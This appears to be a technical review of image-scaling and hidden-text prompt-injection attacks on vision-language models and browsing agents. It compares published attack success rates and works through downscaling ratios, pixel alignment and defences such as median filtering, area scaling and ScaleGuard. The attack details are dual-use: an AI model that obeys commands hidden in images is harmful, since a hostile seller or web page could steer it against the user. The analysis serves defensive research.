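At full size, a person can sometimes see hidden letters of this kind more easily than a model can. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, each of 300 images had two overlapping texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, six current models copied at most 1% of the shaded texts exactly, but ten human participants copied 96.3%. At 64 × 64 pixels, the models copied 93.7% to 100% of the shaded texts and none of the outlined ones. The participants could view the images from any distance, so they may have stepped back or squinted to read the shading.

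An aliasing attack is meant to deceive a person who checks the original image, but an image like these could instead get past a model. For example, if the marketplace used a VLM to screen full-size product photos, the model might miss a message that a shopper would notice.

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, found the same effect in generated scenes. They hid words in 56 pictures and objects in another 56, using an image generator with an add-on that makes the scene follow a given shape. When asked directly about the full-size pictures, none of eleven models found more than 1.78% of the words. Even when the question named the hidden word, no model confirmed more than 5.36%. After they shrank the pictures to 32–128 pixels, the models found 91% to 100% of the words.

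Changing the brightness and contrast almost never helped, although Li and colleagues tried this on only one picture with five models. When they shrank the same picture to different sizes, all five models could read the word between 32 and 128 pixels, and none could between 128 and 512.

Li and colleagues suggest that a full-size picture gives the model too many near-identical tokens, about 1,000 compared with about 10 after shrinking. But a larger picture produces more tokens anyway, so the count may not be why the model misses the hidden text. In one of their defence tests, Zhao and colleagues shrank pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them to 512 before giving them to a Qwen model. This restored the number of pixels but not the texture. For 68 of 100 pictures, the model missed the hidden text in the original but read it in this copy. The loss of texture therefore explains the result better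 than the number of tokens does.

### How the effect depends on the amount of shrinking

Zhao and colleagues built their attack with the same kind of generator. Their program produced scenes with short commands worked into the texture and showed each scene to Qwen2.5-VL at 64 and 512 pixels. It kept the scenes in which the model found the command only at the smaller size, and used them to train the generator further. The share of new scenes that passed this check rose from 29.52% to 65.38% over three batches.

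For the main test, the researchers combined 30 commands with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 images, and fixed this set before querying four commercial models. They asked each model to describe the image and any text it could see. A separate model then judged from the reply whether the tested model had found the command. An attack counted as successful if the tested model missed the command at 512 pixels but found it in the smaller copy.

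| Width of the copy | Downscaling ratio | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini-3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 px | 8 | 60.33% | 57.67% | 62.67% | 54.33% | 58.75% |
| 128 px | 4 | 15.3% | 30.7% | 17.7% | 7.0% | 17.68% |
| 224 px | 2.3 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 6.85% |
| 336 px | 1.5 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 5.60% |

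The attack works well on all four models at a ratio of 8 and poorly at 2.3 or less. Some of the remaining 5.60% may be chance, because a model can miss faint text in one reply and find it in the next reply to the same image. Zhao and colleagues could have measured this by testing the 512-pixel images twice, but they don't report doing so.

The 300 images are also less varied than their number suggests, because each command appears in ten of them. The researchers leave testing on commands not used in training to future work, so the rate for a new command could be lower.

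Further training explains only part of the attack's advantage over simpler methods. The same type of generator without that training averaged 41.08% at 64 pixels. But Zhao and colleagues ran it with a stronger setting for the letter shapes, 2.1 instead of 1.5. This makes the letters easier to read at full size, and their definition counts readable letters at that size as a failure.

They did not test whether people could see the text. Li and colleagues used settings of 1.2 to 1.4 and found that higher settings left unnatural marks in the images. The settings may not be exactly comparable after further training, but people may well notice letters in some of the images.

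Few current systems would shrink a 512-pixel image to 64 pixels. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) gives 224 or 336 pixels as typical input sizes for vision encoders, and some systems divide larger images into tiles. None of the pixel limits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish would shrink a 512-pixel square. An attacker could get the same eightfold reduction with a much larger image, if the service accepted it, but Zhao and colleagues tested only 512-pixel originals.

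### What the web-agent test measured

The web-agent test did not isolate the effect of shrinking, so it does not establish that the attack works through screenshots. Zhao and colleagues put each image on a web page at its full 512 × 512 pixels, in a 1920 × 1080 browser window. With their images, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden command in 67.67% of runs and GPT-4o in 30.33%.

If GPT-4o's interface followed OpenAI's published rule, it shrank the screenshot to 1365 × 768 and the image to about 364 pixels. In the earlier test, GPT-4o's success rate with 336-pixel copies was at most 10.7%. The web-agent test gave a higher rate partly because it did not require the model to miss the command at full size. The task also told the agent to look for hidden text. In at least one run, a control on the page matched the hidden command, which could have helped an agent guess an unclear word.

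Both models rarely took harmful actions, doing so in about 4% of runs compared with about 2% in the baseline. If the runs were independent, each difference has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so chance could explain both. The paper does not define the baseline, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

An agent exploring the page could fairly easily trigger one of the attacker's elements without obeying the image. The page had ten such elements and only six ordinary controls, and the agent's instructions were to use the controls. The test shows that agents told to look for hidden text often find it, but it is not evidence that resizing the screenshot revealed the text or that the text reliably changed what the agents did.

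### The Chameleon results

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a much higher success rate for an attack that adjusts the image after each reply from the model. The abstract gives an ASR of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash across different scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for static attacks, which don't adapt. Neither figure appears in the rest of the paper. The results section gives 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, but it doesn't describe the static attacks or report results for them.

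The trials used only 20 images and one model. Zeeshan and Satti count an attack as successful if it achieves "the injected prompt or adversarial goal", but they don't say what the injected prompts were or how they judged the replies. They also report how often the altered images caused any unintended classification or response. This rate equals the ASR for both search methods, so the two measures may count the same thing.

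If any unintended reply counts, the test needs a control with unaltered images. One of the five questions asked Gemini to identify anomalies in the image, and another asked it to rate its confidence. Replies to these questions can vary without an attack, and noise in an image is an anomaly. Zeeshan and Satti report no control.

The search method also makes it doubtful that the images contained readable text. The program started from random noise rather than a picture of a message, and it used an average of 12 to 16 queries per trial. The replies to so few queries give very little information for forming letters in an image of 4368 × 4368 pixels, which has about 57 million colour values. The query counts are also inconsistent with the method, because one search kept 20 candidate images at a time. Testing each candidate once would take 20 queries, more than the reported average of 15.84.

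Success rates were between 86% and 92% for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and Zeeshan and Satti conclude that the attack transfers almost completely between resizing methods. An aliasing attack should not transfer this well, because each method weights different pixels. The altered images may have changed Gemini's replies in another way, such as by adding visible noise. So the gap between 84.5% and 32.1% is not good evidence that adaptive scaling attacks work better than static ones.

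### From an uploaded file to a screenshot

Trail of Bits' most detailed example involves a user uploading an image file to Gemini CLI, and the abstract of the firm's Black Hat talk also describes platforms that shrink uploads. The attacker chooses an uploaded file's dimensions and every pixel in it. In a screenshot, however, the seller's photo is only part of a larger image, and the user's screen and the agent's settings determine how much that image shrinks.

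Before the agent captures the photo, the browser resizes it to fit the page layout, and a high-density screen may require further resizing. *WebInject* (2025), which studies optimised noise on web pages, finds that a page's pixel values differ from those in its screenshot on both monitors tested. Its method accounts for the target monitor's dimensions and colour profile, which a seller doesn't have without knowing which agent will visit.

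The attack also depends on where the photo appears in the screenshot. If an agent's software shrinks screenshots by a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, it keeps one pixel in each 4 × 4 block, and the seller's altered pixels have to fall on exactly those pixels. If the photo can appear at any position, they line up in one case out of 16. Scrolling the page by a single pixel can make the hidden text disappear or appear, so an agent that takes many screenshots gives the attacker more than one chance.

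*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) argues that the other content on a web page usually varies more than the geometry. That may be true for attacks that tolerate small shifts, but an aliasing attack does not tolerate them. An attacker who owns the whole page has more control than the seller, because the page can adapt its layout to the browser window. The attacker would still need to know how the agent's software resizes the screenshot.

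Noise attacks show that these obstacles can sometimes be overcome. In *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made small patches of optimised noise that hijack an agent when its screenshot captures them on a desktop background or in a social media post. They had to account for screenshot resizing, and they report that the patches work across different screen layouts. This is not an image-scaling attack, because the noise acts on the model directly and contains no text that shrinking would reveal.

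### Shrinking a screenshot from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels

Common screenshot ratios leave little room for aliasing. Shrinking a screenshot from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels wide gives a ratio of

2,560 ÷ 1,568 ≈ 1.63

At this ratio, the two-pixel-wide bilinear kernels overlap. Every source pixel is within 0.82 pixels of a sample position in each direction, so every pixel gets some weight. The seller therefore has no unused pixels in which to keep the original photo intact.

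By the same least-squares method as before, the seller would have to change the screenshot's pixels by at least 90 levels (root mean square) to shift a large area of the model view by 100 levels. The minimum was 50 at a ratio of 4, and with antialiasing it is about 100 at any ratio. The hidden text would therefore be almost as strong on the user's screen as in the model view.

A seller could accept a much weaker shift and rely on the model to read faint letters. But the attack would then depend more on low contrast than on scaling, like the attack on Comet that Chaikin and Sahib reported.

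Nearest-neighbour scaling is more vulnerable because it uses only about 37.5% of the pixels at this ratio. Shifting an area by 100 levels would take a typical change of 61 levels, which is still easy to see on a smooth surface.

Large soft letters don't depend on the kernel, but this ratio is too low for them as well. If the shop page shows the seller's photo 512 pixels wide, the photo reaches the model at about 314 pixels. Zhao and colleagues measured average success rates of 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336 pixels.

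The table extends the calculation to other documented limits, assuming that the photo is 512 CSS pixels wide and the software uses bilinear scaling with a fixed kernel width.

| Screenshot and limit | Downscaling ratio | Share of pixels used | Width of the photo in the model view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2560 × 1440, GPT-6 Astra at "original" | 1 | 100% | 512 px |
| 2560 × 1440, long side of 1,568 px | 1.63 | 100% | 314 px |
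| 2560 × 1440, GPT-4o | 1.88 | 100% | 273 px |
| 3840 × 2160 at a device pixel ratio of 2, GPT-4o | 2.81 | 51% | 364 px |
| 2560 × 1440, GPT-6 Astra at "low" | 5 | 16% | 102 px |
| 3840 × 2160 at a device pixel ratio of 2, GPT-6 Astra at "low" | 7.5 | 7% | 137 px |

Only the "low" setting produces downscaling ratios like those in successful attacks. It also makes ordinary page text illegible, so a developer is unlikely to choose it for an agent that has to read pages. Capturing a whole page in one image is a more likely cause of a high ratio. A capture 6,000 pixels high has a ratio of 3.8 when shrunk to meet the 1,568-pixel limit.

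If the agent zooms in and captures the photo's region at full resolution, the software may not need to shrink it, in which case the hidden text does not emerge.

### Thumbnails and files

A web page can shrink a photo much more than resizing the screenshot does. Suppose the shop's search results show the seller's 512-pixel photo as a 128-pixel-wide thumbnail. The browser shrinks the photo by a factor of 4, and resizing the screenshot reduces it further, to about 78 pixels. Zhao and colleagues measured average success rates of 58.75% at 64 pixels and 17.68% at 128, so a model might well read large soft letters in such a thumbnail.

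The shopper would have a chance to read them too, because the browser shrinks the photo before displaying it. They would stay hidden only from someone who checked the original file, such as a moderator. That may be enough if the agent works alone. If the marketplace makes its own thumbnails, its resizing would probably destroy an aliasing attack but could make soft letters more visible. None of the experiments tested an agent with thumbnails.

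No one appears to have published a demonstration of an image-scaling attack through a live agent's screenshot. Zhao and colleagues used screenshots in a test environment but did not show that resizing revealed the text, and the attack on Comet used faint text rather than resizing. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that the attack is impossible, since few researchers seem to have tried it.

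An agent can also receive the seller's photo as a file. If it downloads the photo and opens it with an image-reading tool, the whole file goes through the resizing step, as it would after an upload. The seller then controls the dimensions and every pixel again, and the photo's position on the page no longer matters. Some applications may do the same by collecting the image files from a page and sending them to the model separately. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user supplied the file, so it does not show that an agent would fetch and open one by itself. If an agent does, the conditions for an image-scaling attack are much closer to those of the 2025 demonstrations than to those of a screenshot.

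## Defences that change or check the image

Shrinking an image can hide an attacker's text or reveal it, and most defences that act on the image address only one of these effects. For example, a malicious seller could put the text in an ordinary pop-up, or in a product photo where it appears only after shrinking. A defence that stops the photo attack usually doesn't stop the pop-up.

| Measure | Text that appears only after shrinking | Ordinary text, legible at full size |
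|---|---|---|
| Refuse oversized images instead of shrinking them | prevents it | no protection; small text stays easier to read |
| Show the user the model view | lets a person notice it | no protection |
| Average all pixels when shrinking | stops aliasing attacks but not large soft letters | no protection |
| Rebuild the pixels an attacker could use | stops aliasing attacks | no protection |
| Look for traces of a scaling attack | detects many aliasing attacks | no protection |
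| Compare the text at several scales | detects some large soft letters | no protection |
| Blur, compress or lower the resolution | little protection, and more shrinking can reveal text | can make small text illegible |

### Giving the model the image the user sees

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling them. A service whose model accepts images up to 1,500 pixels wide would then reject a photo 6,000 pixels wide rather than shrink it and reveal any hidden text. The user might reveal the text by shrinking the photo with other software, but could then check the smaller copy before uploading it.

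An agent can't reject a screenshot that is too large, because it needs to see the page. The developer can instead run the agent on a virtual display that fits the model's limits, such as the 1280 × 800 pixels Anthropic recommends for web applications. This removes the resizing step, but the 14-pixel text in the seller's pop-up then reaches the model at 14 pixels instead of about 8. A developer who does this to stop hidden text may see more attacks succeed with ordinary text.

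Trail of Bits advises developers whose software has to change an image to show the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. The preview has to appear at actual size, because a browser that shrinks it would show the user a different image from the one the model receives. Previews are less useful for an agent that works alone and takes dozens of screenshots, since nobody is there to look at them. Logging the images the model received would at least let an investigator see what the agent acted on.

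Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, especially a design in which text in an image can't start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation makes an attack less likely to succeed after the model has obeyed it, so it works against the pop-up as well as the photo. It depends on the developer classing the right calls as sensitive and on the user reading each request, and it doesn't stop hidden text from distorting a summary.

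### Shrinking images with every pixel

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, because scaling attacks are not limited to the three common algorithms. Quiring and colleagues are more optimistic about area scaling. They argue that a safe algorithm should use every source pixel and weight them all equally. Area scaling does this by averaging all the source pixels under each output pixel, and it was available in the versions of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow that they examined.

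The standard attack does not work on area scaling, so the researchers designed two new ones. One spreads small changes over every pixel in a block. The other turns as few pixels as possible fully black or white until the block's average reaches the target. Both produced the intended small image every time, but part of the hidden picture was visible in every large image. The second attack typically had to change about half the pixels, and never fewer than 28%.

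The researchers then let the attacker choose the photograph that best matched each hidden picture. This made the changes smaller, but the researchers could still see the hidden picture in every case. The average similarity between the original and altered photographs rose from 8.6 to 16 decibels for the first attack and from 6.7 to 12 for the second. The researchers regarded anything above 25 as a strong match and anything below 15 as a failed disguise. The first attack's average is slightly above the 15-decibel limit, so the conclusion that its disguise failed rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images.

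Readable letters need less contrast than a convincing picture of an animal, and nobody appears to have tested how well an attacker can hide text in an image that will be shrunk with area scaling. Area scaling averages pixels, which limits the hiding because any letters in the small copy must also exist in the large one as differences in average brightness. An attacker can still cover those differences with fine texture, as Zhao and colleagues did, and area scaling had almost no effect on their attack.

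Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also use every pixel, but with unequal weights. Quiring and colleagues tried to exploit the unequal weights with an attack that could change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 levels. It produced the intended small image in none of 120 attempts on bilinear scaling and one of 120 on bicubic, and the hidden picture was plainly visible in that one.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also recommends antialiasing, and argues that disabling these attacks is simpler and may matter more than detecting them.

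Safe resampling takes longer than copying a few pixels, and weighting pixels equally can blur detail that the model needs. The attacker's pixels also still count towards the average. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, the remaining traces of the hidden picture were too weak for the classifier to identify it, but they sometimes stopped the classifier from identifying the original.

### Rebuilding the pixels an attacker can use

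For developers who can't change the resizing method, Quiring and colleagues propose repairing the image before resizing it. Their software identifies the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. The neighbours come from a window twice as wide and high as the downscaling ratio, excluding any other pixels that the resizing method will use, since the attacker may have altered those too. An attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window to control the median.

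Suppose software will shrink a light photo by a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, and an attacker has darkened one pixel in each block of 16. A median filter with an 8-by-8-pixel window removes the hidden text before the photo shrinks, because nearly all the pixels in the window are untouched and the median is therefore light.

The filter stopped every standard attack in the test. The classifier recovered its original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images and kept it for at least 98.9% of unaltered photographs. With a faster version of the filter that copies a random neighbouring pixel, the classifier recovered its answer for 88.1% to 97.7% of attack images. Both versions took roughly a tenth of the time the classifier needed to process an image.

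Attackers who knew about the median filter had to be able to change about 40% of the pixels in each window before many attacks worked. Changing 20% already left clear traces. In a user study, participants noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases, and in most of the others the image was too distorted for them to recognise much.

To repair an image, the filter needs pixels that the resizing method ignores. Bilinear scaling from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels uses every pixel, so the filter as described would have no clean neighbouring pixels to use. This limitation matters less because an aliasing attack can also do little at that ratio.

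### Detecting a scaling attack

Detection is useful even when an attack is prevented, because prevention does not show a marketplace which seller uploaded the image. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detection for a different reason: preventive measures can lower image quality and may not fit an existing system. A detector can also protect a commercial system whose resizing code the customer cannot change.

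*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two ways of detecting these attacks. Frequency methods detect the regular spacing of the altered pixels. If software shrinks a photo from 6,000 to 1,500 pixels wide, the attacker's changes repeat every four pixels, or 1,500 times across the photo. The photo's frequency spectrum, which gives the strength of each repeating pattern, then has peaks at 1,500 and 3,000 repetitions. Ordinary photographs can also have peaks, for example from a radiator grille, but usually not at exactly these frequencies.

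Spatial methods alter the image and measure how much it changes. One method shrinks the image and enlarges it again, while another applies a median filter. Both change an ordinary photograph only a little but an attack image a lot.

The researchers tested each method on equal numbers of attack images and ordinary photographs, so guessing would be 50% accurate. They set the thresholds on separate images to give about 1% false alarms. The hidden picture replaced the whole small image, appeared in it at 30% strength, or covered only a small patch of it.

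| Method | Whole image | 30% strength | Small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from the expected places | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected places | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Change after the median filter | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Change after shrinking and enlarging | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |

Hidden text probably falls between these cases. It covers more of the image than the 15 × 15 pixel patch but leaves most of the original unchanged. The spatial methods did poorly on patches and weak pictures, which suggests they could miss a short line of text. Checking the image section by section raised their accuracy on patches to about 76%.

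The frequency methods were easier to evade. Attackers lowered one method's accuracy on whole-image attacks from 99.9% to 63.1% by weakening the expected peaks, and 84% of the attacks still fooled the classifier. Adding false peaks nearby lowered the other method's accuracy to 61.9%, with 99% of attacks still working. The attack images lost some brightness and contrast from these changes.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck conclude that the spatial methods withstand such attackers, but they base this on how the methods work and did not run new adaptive attacks. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small image, so an attacker cannot hide the picture again. They rely on the 2020 tests for the median filter. They recommend using both kinds of method together and keeping preventive measures.

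*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) describes an attack that combines scaling with noise optimised against the model. The detection tests did not include this attack, and their detection rates may not apply to it because the downscaled image doesn't have to show a complete hidden picture.

A detector that checks every screenshot an agent takes also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% per image and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 screenshots has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate could be higher on screenshots, because the researchers set their thresholds on photographs, and web pages contain many regular patterns of lines and letters.

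### ScaleGuard

The letters in Zhao and colleagues' textured scenes do not depend on altered pixels at a fixed spacing, so there is no reason to expect the frequency methods to find them. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector, ScaleGuard, that compares the text in an image at different sizes. Zeeshan and Satti also suggest consistency checks across scales, but only as future work.

ScaleGuard works in four steps:

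1. It takes one view of the image at 512 pixels.
2. It makes nine smaller views, at 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling. (Lanczos is similar to bicubic but uses more pixels.)
3. It compares the text found in each view.
4. It rejects the image if text that is missing from the full view appears consistently in the smaller ones.

The small views must agree because models often produce words when they cannot read an image, and a stray word in one view should not be enough to reject a photo. Zhao and colleagues used 30 attack images and 30 clean ones to set thresholds for how many views must agree and how similar their text must be. They then tested ScaleGuard on other scenes with the same thresholds.

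| Test | Attack images | ASR without ScaleGuard | ASR with ScaleGuard | Attack images rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 40.0% | 0 of 70 |
| After one round of adaptation | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |

Of the 43 original attacks that worked without ScaleGuard, 17 still worked with it. The sizes ScaleGuard uses may explain some of these misses. In the earlier tests, far fewer commands were readable at 128 pixels than at 64, so many commands may appear in only three of the nine small views. Requiring fewer views to agree would catch more of them but could also reject more clean images.

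In the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the finished detector. Zhao and colleagues trained their image generator on eight successful images that had evaded it, then made new images of other scenes. ScaleGuard rejected fewer of the new images, but fewer of them worked in the first place, so the attacker's success rate fell. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a determined attacker could use many more images and much more training, and the commands were the same in every part of the test.

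The size of the effect depends on how the researchers judged success. With a stricter judge, the attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 5.7% for the original attack and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the adapted attack. The second drop, from seven successes to three, could be due to chance.

Zero false alarms in 70 clean images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and zero in 40 images with a rate of up to about 7%. The two sets share some scenes, so combining them would overstate the evidence. The clean images were also counterparts of the attack scenes rather than web pages. A shop page contains logos, patterned photos and small print, any of which might be read as different words at different sizes.

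ScaleGuard processes ten views of every image, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes. If it sends the small views at their actual sizes, the ten together have only about twice as many pixels as the full view. But it still has to extract the text from each view, and the extra time would accumulate for an agent that takes a screenshot with nearly every action.

ScaleGuard would not reject the seller's pop-up, because its text is legible in the full view. It might also miss an aliasing attack, because text designed to appear at 1,500 pixels wide with one particular kernel would probably be absent from all nine small views. To catch that text, ScaleGuard would need a view made at the same size and with the same method that the real system uses.

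### Blur and compression

Simple changes to the image did almost nothing against Zhao and colleagues' hidden text. They tried each on 100 attack images, with an ASR of 68% before any defence:

| Change to the image | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
| Median of each 3 × 3 block of pixels | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 69% |
| Light blur (σ = 1) | 67% |
| Random masking, repeated five times | 68% |

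Light blur fails because the letters are large. If about ten letters fit across a 512-pixel image and the strokes in each repeat about three times, the strokes are roughly 17 pixels apart. The formula for Gaussian blur implies that they keep about 93% of their contrast, while texture that repeats every 4 pixels keeps only 29%. The blur therefore removes more of the texture hiding the letters than of the letters themselves.

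Ordinary injected text can be much smaller, and blur and compression affect it more. Chen and colleagues tested several defences on the images they had designed to trigger a tool call. To remove detail, they either saved the image as a low-quality JPEG or halved its resolution and enlarged it again. Two other defences left the image unchanged. One was a system prompt instruction to treat text in images as data. The other added a transcript of the image, with a warning before and after it not to follow any instructions it contained.

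| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving and restoring resolution | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| System prompt | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Transcript with warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Halving the resolution was the most effective defence for GPT-5.5, but telling the model how to treat the text worked better for Claude and Gemini. Gemini's result is consistent with the earlier size test, in which even 8-pixel text worked against it most of the time. A developer who tested halving only on GPT-5.5 would greatly overestimate how well it protects the other two.

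Chen and colleagues refined each image against the undefended model and only then applied the defences, so the attacks were not adapted to any of them. An attacker who expected the halving could double the size of the letters to preserve their detail. The sentence might then need two lines instead of one, which is a minor obstacle in a pop-up. The comparison also covers only attack success, not how many of the users' own questions the models could still answer from the blurred documents.

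### Whether low resolution can protect an agent

Lowering the resolution hides text according to its size, whoever wrote it. On a screen with a device pixel ratio of 1, the smallest page text a model can read is

smallest legible text on the page = smallest text the model can read ÷ scale factor

If a model can read text 5 pixels high, a scale factor of 0.61 makes page text below about 8 pixels illegible, and a factor of 0.5 raises that limit to 10 pixels. To hide the seller's 14-pixel pop-up text, the developer would need a factor below 0.36, which would shrink a screenshot 2,560 pixels wide to about 914 pixels. Prices and delivery charges in 14-pixel type would also become illegible. The seller could then make the pop-up legible again by enlarging its text to 20 pixels, or about 7 pixels after downscaling, but the user could not enlarge the prices because the shop sets their size.

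Lowering the resolution could make an attacker's review unreadable, since someone who can only write a review usually can't enlarge the text, but an agent that compares products may need to read other reviews in the same font. Low resolution is a more plausible defence for an agent that only has to find large buttons or pictures and never needs to read text as small as the attacker's. It can make an agent that reads pages less useful, as Liu and colleagues' coarse images made Qwen worse at answering ordinary questions.

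Zooming in on a price also captures the seller's small text next to it at full resolution. Turning zoom off would prevent this, but the agent would lose its main way of reading small text on a shrunken page.

Lower resolution can also help an attacker whose hidden text appears when an image is downscaled, because the image is shrunk more. For example, GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting makes the 14-pixel text in the seller's pop-up illegible, but it can shrink a product photo enough to make large, soft letters readable. Area scaling would protect against aliasing at that ratio, but not against those letters.

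A resolution that hides text from one model may not hide it from another. By the thresholds in *Hawkeye*, injected text 6 pixels high is too small for GPT-4o to read reliably but is legible to most of the other commercial models. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to one of those models would lose most of the protection, even with the same screenshots.
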